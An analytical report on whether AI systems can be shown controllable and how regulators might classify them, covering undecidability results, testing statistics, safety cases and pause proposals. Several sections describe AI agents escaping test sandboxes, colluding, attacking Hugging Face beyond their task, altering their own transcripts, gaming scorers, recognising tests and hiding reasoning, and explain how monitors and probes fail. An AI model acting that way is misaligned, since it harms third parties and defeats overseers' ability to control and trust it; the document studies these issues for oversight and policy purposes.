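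### What a checker can still do

The theorems don't rule out a checker that approves only programs that come with a proof of safety and rejects the rest. Such a checker will never approve a dangerous program if its rules of proof are sound, but it will reject some safe ones.

Pérez-Acle shows that some rejections of safe programs are unavoidable. Suppose a program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a proof, because the program would then do the forbidden thing. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm, but the checker can't approve it. A person who trusts the checker can see from this reasoning that the program is safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a related result, that an AI system which is accurate and trusted at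 detecting harmful behaviour can't match human reasoning at that task.

Programs like this are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that short tests usually gave the right answer. This is reassuring about programs that arise by accident, but less so about a capable AI system that writes its own code and has a reason to get past the checker.

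A time limit makes a perfect checker possible in principle, because the checker can run the program for the permitted time and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend about the whole permitted time on some programs. For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them one by one.

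The wording of a safety rule also affects whether observers can confirm a breach. They can confirm that a program has broken the rule "never open the safe" when they see the safe open. They can't always confirm a breach of "answer every customer eventually", because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow. A legal duty to stop on command therefore needs a time limit, so that an inspector can tell when a system has broken it.

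Yampolskiy concedes that Rice's theorem and the containment proof concern arbitrary programs, and he quotes Stuart Russell's reply that people will design AI systems themselves and so won't have to control a machine from outer space. He answers with a rough estimate based on a large AI conference, where the main event draws over 10,000 researchers and a safety workshop draws about 100. He estimates that even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. He concludes that there is a 91% chance of facing what amounts to an arbitrary program.

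Conference attendance is a poor basis for such a figure, and others can still examine a particular program even if its developers neglected safety. If the estimate were right, it would also support a law that allows only checkable designs, because the law would change what developers build. But Yampolskiy has a point about current practice. Developers train today's models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they have no specification of the whole system to start a proof from.

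AI systems that modify themselves are harder to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle verify a fixed system at one moment, but he proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can be given lasting safety certificates, and that such systems are narrow.

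The mathematics supports the part about change better than the part about narrowness. Gumbau Mezquita includes open-ended self-modification in his definition of AGI. The more common definition concerns only the range of work a system can do, so a model could qualify as AGI even if its developer never let it change. The developer could also allow changes but require a new check before each one, as aviation regulators do when a manufacturer redesigns a part. This would slow improvement, but the delay may be acceptable.

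### Programmes for provable safety

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning the idea of a cautious checker into a way of building AI. It accepts that no method can test every AI model for alignment. Instead, developers would assemble models from a finite set of operations that people have already proved to be aligned, and would require every model to finish its work in a finite number of steps. The proof of alignment would then come from the design, so nobody would have to test an unknown model afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes each system checkable but gives no guarantee about what a self-modifying system becomes next.

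Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a broader proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful software to carry a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements, and hardware to run only software that has such a proof. AI systems would do the hard work of finding the proofs. People wouldn't need to trust those systems, because a small, simple program can check a finished proof.

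Dalrymple and colleagues set out a similar approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, including people, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can check. The certificate may state a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm, so complete certainty isn't required. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed work in this direction with a £59 million programme.

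Formal proof works on a small scale. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. But seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Gerwin Klein, who led that work, is one of the sceptics Yampolskiy quotes. He said that if people want a system with truly unexpected behaviour, "you cannot verify that it is safe".

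The weakest part of these programmes is probably the model of the world. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, objected years earlier that a proof about a real machine depends on the current understanding of physics, which may change. Jilk, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, made the more practical objection that nobody has a complete physical model linking an agent's actions to their results. For example, someone might prove that a hospital's drug-ordering agent never exceeds the maximum dose for the patient's recorded weight. If a nurse types 80 kilograms instead of 8, the proof still holds, but the child gets ten times the right dose. The proof is worth having because it removes one source of danger, but it doesn't ensure that the recorded weight is correct.

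No developer has published a proof of this kind for a frontier model that works as an agent in the open world. The programmes therefore give a reason to think controllable designs may exist, but they can't yet certify the systems that companies sell.

### Three groups of systems

The proofs and the programmes both suggest that a regulator would need to sort AI systems into three groups instead of two: those shown to be controllable, those shown to be uncontrollable, and those whose status is unknown.

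The controllable group contains the tic-tac-toe program and other small, fixed programs that engineers have verified. Some larger systems could join it if people limit what those systems can do. For example, a program that recommends drug doses on a computer without a network connection may be impossible to understand fully, but a hospital can show that it cannot order anything.

A released computer worm that accepts no commands is uncontrollable, at least by its author, but few cases are this clear. When an agent ignores a shutdown order, one way of stopping it has failed, but its operator may still be able to cut the power or cancel its passwords. Showing that a system is uncontrollable requires ruling out every available means of control, so Yudkowsky's warning about universal claims applies here too.

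Almost every capable AI system is in the unknown group. Nobody has proved that general-purpose models working as agents can be controlled, or that they can't. The undecidability theorems don't show that any of these systems is uncontrollable, because undecidability is a property of a question about many programs, not of one product. A system can change groups when researchers find a proof or its operator removes some of its permissions.

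Most frontier models have not been shown to be either controllable or uncontrollable. A ban on systems shown to be uncontrollable would therefore leave nearly every frontier model on the market, while a law allowing only systems shown to be controllable would remove nearly all of them.

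## How could a regulator tell which class a system belongs to?

A regulator can look at how a system behaves in tests and in use, what inspectors find inside it, and the developer's safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe. Tests can prove that people failed to control a system in particular conditions, but a clean record doesn't prove that people will always be able to control it. Inspection and safety cases reduce this doubt but don't remove it. When a system's class remains in doubt, as it does for most frontier models, its classification depends on how the law treats unsettled cases.

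### What a test record proves

Suppose a regulator gives an AI agent 300 orders to stop, and it obeys every one. This rules out a high failure rate but not a low one. An agent that ignored 1% of orders would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of obeying all 300, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, an agent would ignore about 10,000 of every million orders.

The same calculation works for any number of clean runs, n. The upper bound is the failure rate p that satisfies

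(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n it is very close to 3/n. Take the rule imagined earlier, under which a nurse must be able to halt a hospital's drug-ordering agent in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. To show that an agent meets it, testers would need about 30,000 halts without a failure. At ten seconds each, that would take three and a half days. But if each test were a task that takes the agent a full day, a single copy would need 82 years. Testers could run a thousand copies side by side and finish in a month, provided that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

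Failures are more informative than successes. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. At least one such action occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8.2%. The Wilson method, a standard way of allowing for chance, gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing 19 by 122 would be misleading because an agent that oversteps once may well do so again in the same run.

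Even the bottom of that interval is about one run in 22, which is far too many for most serious work. However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between the tests and ordinary use. The rate in an office might be much lower if the testers chose tasks that make overstepping more likely, or higher if customers give agents more permissions than the testers did.

A regulator can also infer little about one model from test results for the previous one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI later tested a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and found that it was less honest than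 GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company dropped the planned release, so the tests caught the worse model before customers had it.

Other failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company, which tests before deployment had not captured. Records of use cover more situations than any test, and the situations are real, but a regulator gets the records only after people have been exposed to the risk, and somebody has to read them. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity broadly since an attack in July 2026,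 and that it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The July attack

That attack is the best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their developer's direction. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software when agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

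The agents mostly seem to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. The attack did not improve their scores.

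Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The July attack also undermines the statistical assumption that failures are independent, because one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others. The 700 participants therefore don't count as 700 separate failures. Testing each agent in complete isolation would have been just as serious a mistake, since testers might have recorded only harmless failures and never seen what the agents could do together.

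### Uncontrollable models or badly run tests?

Some people see these incidents as security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes this view in its title, and there is plenty of evidence for it. OpenAI had not given the test agents the safeguards its commercial products have, and the monitors that read agents' written reasoning were not running during the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't grasp what it meant.

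OpenAI's follow-up test is the best evidence for this reading. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the underlying model hardly changed, its surroundings must matter a great deal. Still, if an agent attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs without safeguards, a hundredfold fall would leave one run in a thousand. OpenAI also designed the test after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

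Fortune (2026) adds that the agents were completing a task and had no malicious intent. Even if so, they may not have been under anyone's control, since malfunctions can also cause loss of control, as Stix and colleagues warn.

The opposing reading, that the models were at fault, also has good evidence. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part, so whatever OpenAI had taught them about limits had some effect, though an uneven one. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. Stronger barriers might have contained that tendency, but they wouldn't have removed it.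 The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra support this reading too, because weak security can't explain why a model attacks a target that nobody asked it to attack.

Both readings are probably right. A company that fails to watch its agents doesn't control them, whatever the agents are like. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. But OpenAI then stopped the runs and locked away the main model's weights. The July attack therefore shows that OpenAI did not control these agents in that setting, but leaves open whether anyone could have.

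A later incident supports the same mixed verdict, because the barrier failed again but people noticed in minutes instead of weeks. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

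A regulator should classify a model together with its safeguards, its permissions and the staff who watch it. A certificate for GPT-6 Astra would mean little unless it also set conditions, such as named filters, no internet access and a responder on duty, and the company kept to them.

### Systems that recognise a test

A regulator who relies on any of these test results assumes that the system behaves the same way outside tests. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert misconduct. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and experiments showed that they took fewer covert actions when they recognized this. Part of the improvement may therefore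 have come from models recognizing the tests.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 30 of 300 clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from the 1% calculated earlier to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can bound the failure rate.

Evidence from 2026 shows that awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and some had read the published paper describing it. Their reasoning about the scorer, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", drove them to take greater risks. A model might also attack a simulated company more freely than a real one because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt, in which case the figure of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra would overstate the danger. So a regulator who learns that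 a model recognises tests knows that the results are less reliable, but not whether they overstate or understate the danger.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further work. This is sensible, though it will miss a model that recognises a test without writing that it has. Testers can also make tests more realistic by replaying tasks that customers gave the system. But a test realistic enough to fool a capable agent may need real websites and accounts, where an agent that misbehaves can do real damage.

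### Looking inside the system

Inspectors can try to avoid this problem by examining how a system arrives at its actions. The easiest material to read is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a task. It often reveals a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI ran its current monitor on the records of the July attack and found that the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

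That figure probably overstates how well the monitor works, because OpenAI had improved it using knowledge of what the July agents did. The September incident is better evidence, since nobody knew about it in advance, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the monitor would succeed.

A chain of thought is also useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent, it may learn to omit its plans from the reasoning and still carry them out. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding this text from the automatic graders used in training. An inspector would need to read the finished model's reasoning and also check that the developer followed this recommendation throughout training.

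The records may be wrong. METR found that agents in the July attack had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been successfully altered in places. All the alterations it saw were small. OpenAI now recommends that developers keep transcripts in storage that no one can overwrite. This would prevent later changes, but it wouldn't correct a record that was already false when it was stored.

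Other methods examine the numbers inside the model instead of the text it writes. An activation probe is a small program that researchers train on examples of a model's internal activity to recognise a pattern, such as one that accompanies an attempt to cheat. A probe might catch a plan that the chain of thought omits.

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attempt to escape supervision, and a probe catches 99% of attempts but also flags 1% of innocent runs. In a million runs, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 attempts and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Such alarms are very useful for deciding which runs deserve a closer look, but close to worthless as proof that a particular system is uncontrollable.

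Probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Business Today. AI models then review the reasoning and actions in the flagged runs, and other agents can read a whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. This saves people a lot of time, but it also means AI systems decide which evidence people see.

A probe also detects only what its designers trained it to detect. If it detects nothing, the system may be harmless, or it may represent a plan in a way that nobody has seen before. Inspecting a model also can't show whether the company will respond to an alarm at night. Inspection can give a regulator reasons to suspect a system or to trust it a little more, but it can't replace evidence about the people and barriers around it.

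### The developer's safety case

A safety case can bring all this evidence together in one argument. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power and explains how companies and governments could use them for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument must be defensible and must concern a given context.

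A safety case is useful because it makes each step of the argument visible. A company might claim, for example, that its monitor detects 99% of dangerous actions, that staff respond in time to 99% of alerts, and that the stop command works 99.9% of the time. The product of these rates is 97.9%, so about one dangerous action in 48 would go unstopped. A regulator can then ask for evidence for each number and ask whether the failures are independent, since an agent able to falsify its records might fool both the monitor and the staff.

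OpenAI proposed a version of this on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The agents behind the July attack had learned some of their bad habits at this stage. The requirement would apply before a model is finished, which matters because those agents broke out while OpenAI was still developing and testing them.

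The guidelines mainly cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and measure how the models behave under the worst conditions. They should repeatedly attack their own isolated environments to find gaps. They should be able to detect dangerous actions as they happen and pause a run automatically before harm results. OpenAI wants staff to write down objections in advance, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve the run. The guidelines also ask for investigations after incidents and for public disclosure.

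OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new levels of capability bring unexpected complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By 18 November the company had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also says that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

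Thezvi welcomed the September proposal but doubted it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that it relies on listing risks, since a capable system may do something that isn't on the list. He also wants a thwarted attempt to count as an incident. That seems right, because a regulator can learn almost as much about a model from a failed escape as from a successful one.

A more basic weakness is that the developer chooses both the claims and the evidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company has an even stronger motive to conclude that its system is safe, since a failed safety case could delay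 its main product.

### Checks by outsiders

Outside assessors can reduce this bias if they get enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers good choices. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
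- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it, because if subversion left no trace, a clean record in tests or in use would prove nothing. Apollo Research's earlier *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) addressed the danger that a system might hide its true capabilities and aims in this way.

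The agreement leaves OpenAI with considerable power over the result. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Thezvi complains that these terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

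METR's work on the July attack shows how much effort an outside inquiry takes even when the company cooperates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. To get through about 1,300 long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on such invitations.

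According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address those causes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. A regulator that had to do this for every new model would quickly fall behind, so it would probably need to reserve full inquiries for serious incidents and the most capable models.

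### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can mistakenly pass an uncontrollable system or bar a controllable one. Stricter tests make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. The table shows how likely systems of different quality are to pass a test that allows no failures, when the law permits at most one failure in 10,000 attempts.

| True failure rate | Within the legal limit? | Chance of 300 clean runs | Chance of 30,000 clean runs |
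|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | No | 74% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | Just | 97% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes | 99.97% | 97% |

A system that fails ten times as often as the law allows will usually pass a test of 300 runs. It will fail a test of 30,000 runs, but a system that just meets the limit will almost always fail that test too. To be confident of passing the longer test, developers would have to build systems much better than the law requires.

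When the evidence doesn't show which class a system belongs to, the law's default decides whether it is allowed. For example, if 90 of 100 systems are controllable and the evidence correctly settles one case in five in each group, 72 controllable systems and 8 uncontrollable ones remain in doubt. Allowing all the systems in doubt would let through the 8 uncontrollable ones, while barring them would stop the 72 controllable ones. Barring them is the better choice if letting through one uncontrollable system does more than nine times as much harm as stopping one controllable system. That is clearly not the case for spelling checkers, but it could easily be for systems that could disable hospitals across a country.

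These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. But the example shows that changing the default only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, whereas better evidence reduces both. Wrongly barring a system is also easier to undo than wrongly approving one. A regulator can approve a barred system later if new evidence appears, but may not be able to reverse the damage an approved one has done.

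The legal default also determines who has to produce the evidence. If a system is lawful until a regulator shows that it is uncontrollable, the developer has little reason to look for failures and some reason to keep quiet about them. A developer who must first show that the system is controllable will pay for extensive tests but will want the results to look good. The stricter default therefore produces more evidence, but it also makes it more important for outsiders to check that evidence.

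OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested a mixture of the two defaults. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they propose that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit, but could carry on without such proof below it. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do.

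This confines the burden to the most capable systems, but someone has to measure when a model reaches the limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, so a model could exceed the limit without anyone outside the company knowing. The proposal also leaves open how to enforce the limits.

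Any law that bars unproven systems also needs an exception for testing, because otherwise nobody could gather the evidence needed to prove them controllable. Both the July attack and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests, so developers should have to show that they can contain a system and stop it quickly before using the exception, even if they can't yet show that it follows instructions.

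## Why stop a type of AI instead of regulating it?

Governments allow most dangerous products under conditions. They license the makers, inspect the factories and let injured customers sue. Supporters of a halt think that these methods are inadequate for AI systems that people may be unable to control. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some failures of a highly capable system would be irreversible.
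2. Liability and correction after the fact work only if someone survives to apply them.
3. Nobody has shown that people can control systems of this class.
4. A delay would give researchers time to show it.
5. The systems that stay lawful can provide most of the benefits.

The fourth premise separates a moratorium from a permanent ban, and the fifth keeps the price of waiting acceptable.

### Failures that nobody can undo

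Critics call the first premise speculative, since nobody has observed an irreversible AI catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow indefinitely. He says any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that a later model will at some point surpass people in intelligence.

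Alexander's reply assumes that the trend continues. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubt that language models can reach human-level intelligence. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence forbids something nobody could build with present methods, and would do little harm as long as its definition excludes ordinary systems. Their doubts are therefore more a reason not to hurry than a reason to reject a narrow ban.

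A system also doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could probably recover from that, so his example is a reason to fear very large failures, but not yet irreversible ones.

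The evidence that AI could cause irreversible harm is mostly opinion. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad result at 5–10%, depending on the wording of the question. That dependence on wording makes the estimate less reliable, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But the survey does show that the fear is common among people who know the technology.

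A case where correction worked shows the second premise most clearly. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the crashes on pressure to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. After the crashes, regulators grounded the model and Boeing redesigned the software. This came too late to save the passengers, but courts, regulators and engineers were still there to correct the problem.

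Liability can prevent harm in advance because companies take care to avoid being sued, but it is a weaker deterrent against harms larger than a company could pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that amount, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

Ordinary regulation can also act before harm occurs. Aviation authorities, for example, approve an aircraft before passengers board it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should now do more than make companies publish their safety practices. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, then proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using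 it internally and when they release it. Authorities could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable.

An authority with such powers could stop a dangerous system in time without a general ban. So the second premise is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits, but it doesn't show that governments need a ban.

### Who has to prove control?

Amodei's principles allow a developer to train a model unless an authority finds a reason to object. A moratorium reverses the burden of proof by prohibiting training until someone has shown that people can control the model.

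Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. The complaint is fair, because a promise to stop on discovering a danger only helps if Anthropic is able to discover it in time.

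The release of OpenAI's Astra model shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator who had to prove danger would have had no case against the release, but the same test results would have stopped it if OpenAI had been required to prove safety.

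OpenAI uses the stricter rule for emergencies inside its own laboratories. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A mistaken pause there wastes some hours of computing. Applying the rule to a whole type of AI could delay its development by years, so the danger must be correspondingly greater to justify it.

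Opponents object that requiring proof of safety would have stopped many useful technologies, since nobody could have shown in advance that railways or cars were safe. But a railway accident kills people on one train, and engineers can improve the signals afterwards. The comparison therefore supports leniency only for systems whose failures stay local, and proposals for a partial ban already treat those systems leniently.

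The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a more philosophical objection to precaution itself, arguing that a rule against taking serious risks can't guide a choice when every option carries one. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, and not building it might leave people to die of diseases that it could have cured. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors could cure his disease, takes the harm from delay seriously.

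Sunstein's objection defeats a bare rule of avoiding serious risks, but it doesn't rule out comparing the two losses. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill 8 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

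The sum leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and relief from poverty and illness, which would favour speed. It also can't show how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If researchers learned nothing in that year, the delay would only postpone both the danger and the cures.

### What would a delay buy?

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

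Opponents of a halt can also use his account of 2023 to argue that safety research needs frontier models. If researchers couldn't study deception until models were able to deceive, then during a long halt they might miss whatever dangers appear in the next generation.

However, Rodriguez points out that developers could stop training more powerful models tomorrow while the public kept using ChatGPT and researchers kept studying it. The objection is therefore weak for the first year or two, when researchers can still learn plenty from existing models, but it gets stronger the longer the halt lasts.

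Another objection is that progress would build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Suppose that each year the number of chips a developer can buy doubles and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result. Effective computing power then quadruples every year. Without a pause, a developer might train a model with 4 times the present level after one year and 16 times after two. After a two-year pause, the developer could go straight from the present level to 16 times that level.

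The resulting model would be no more powerful than the one that would have existed by then without the halt. But nobody would have studied the model in between or had practice with its smaller failures. If the halt bound only the leaders, competitors who were behind could also catch up, which would make the race closer when it restarted.

The example probably exaggerates the jump. Companies buy fewer chips when they are barred from using them for their main purpose, and developers find better methods partly by trying them on large models, which the halt would prevent. Legislators could also lift the halt in steps, first allowing a fourfold increase and then requiring a period of study before the next. This would address most of the objection if the authorities could enforce each step. No government has imposed a long halt on frontier training, so the size of the jump remains a guess.

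The fifth premise supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and research that broad may need general systems that a ban would forbid. Rodriguez replies that people are nowhere near making the most of existing AI, and that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. She may be right about the next few years, but her reply gets weaker the longer a ban lasts, because people will eventually have used up what existing systems offer.

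### Slowing, pausing and prohibiting

People use "pacing" for several of these policies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build systems above a specified capability level. Under that definition, a moratorium is an extreme form of pacing. Amodei uses the word for something milder, which he says doesn't require companies to halt training or technical progress. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

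In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked for even less. In an open letter, they requested tools that would make it possible to pace development, without calling for anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the letter in full.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, rejects slowing AI development as a substitute for a ban. Its founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide and leave other AI alone, including AI for defence and science. Amodei's plan would slow all frontier AI development, whereas Miotti's would in principle let a company improve its products quickly as long as it didn't approach superintelligence.

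Miotti's claim that slowing does nothing is too strong. If an extra year lets researchers find a way to control more capable systems, the danger falls. He would be right if control were impossible, or if companies did the same things in the extra year as in the year before.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. The comparison works if developers can't see the danger coming. If they can, slowing down gives them more time to stop, so the strength of his argument depends largely on how well evaluators can recognise a dangerous system in advance.

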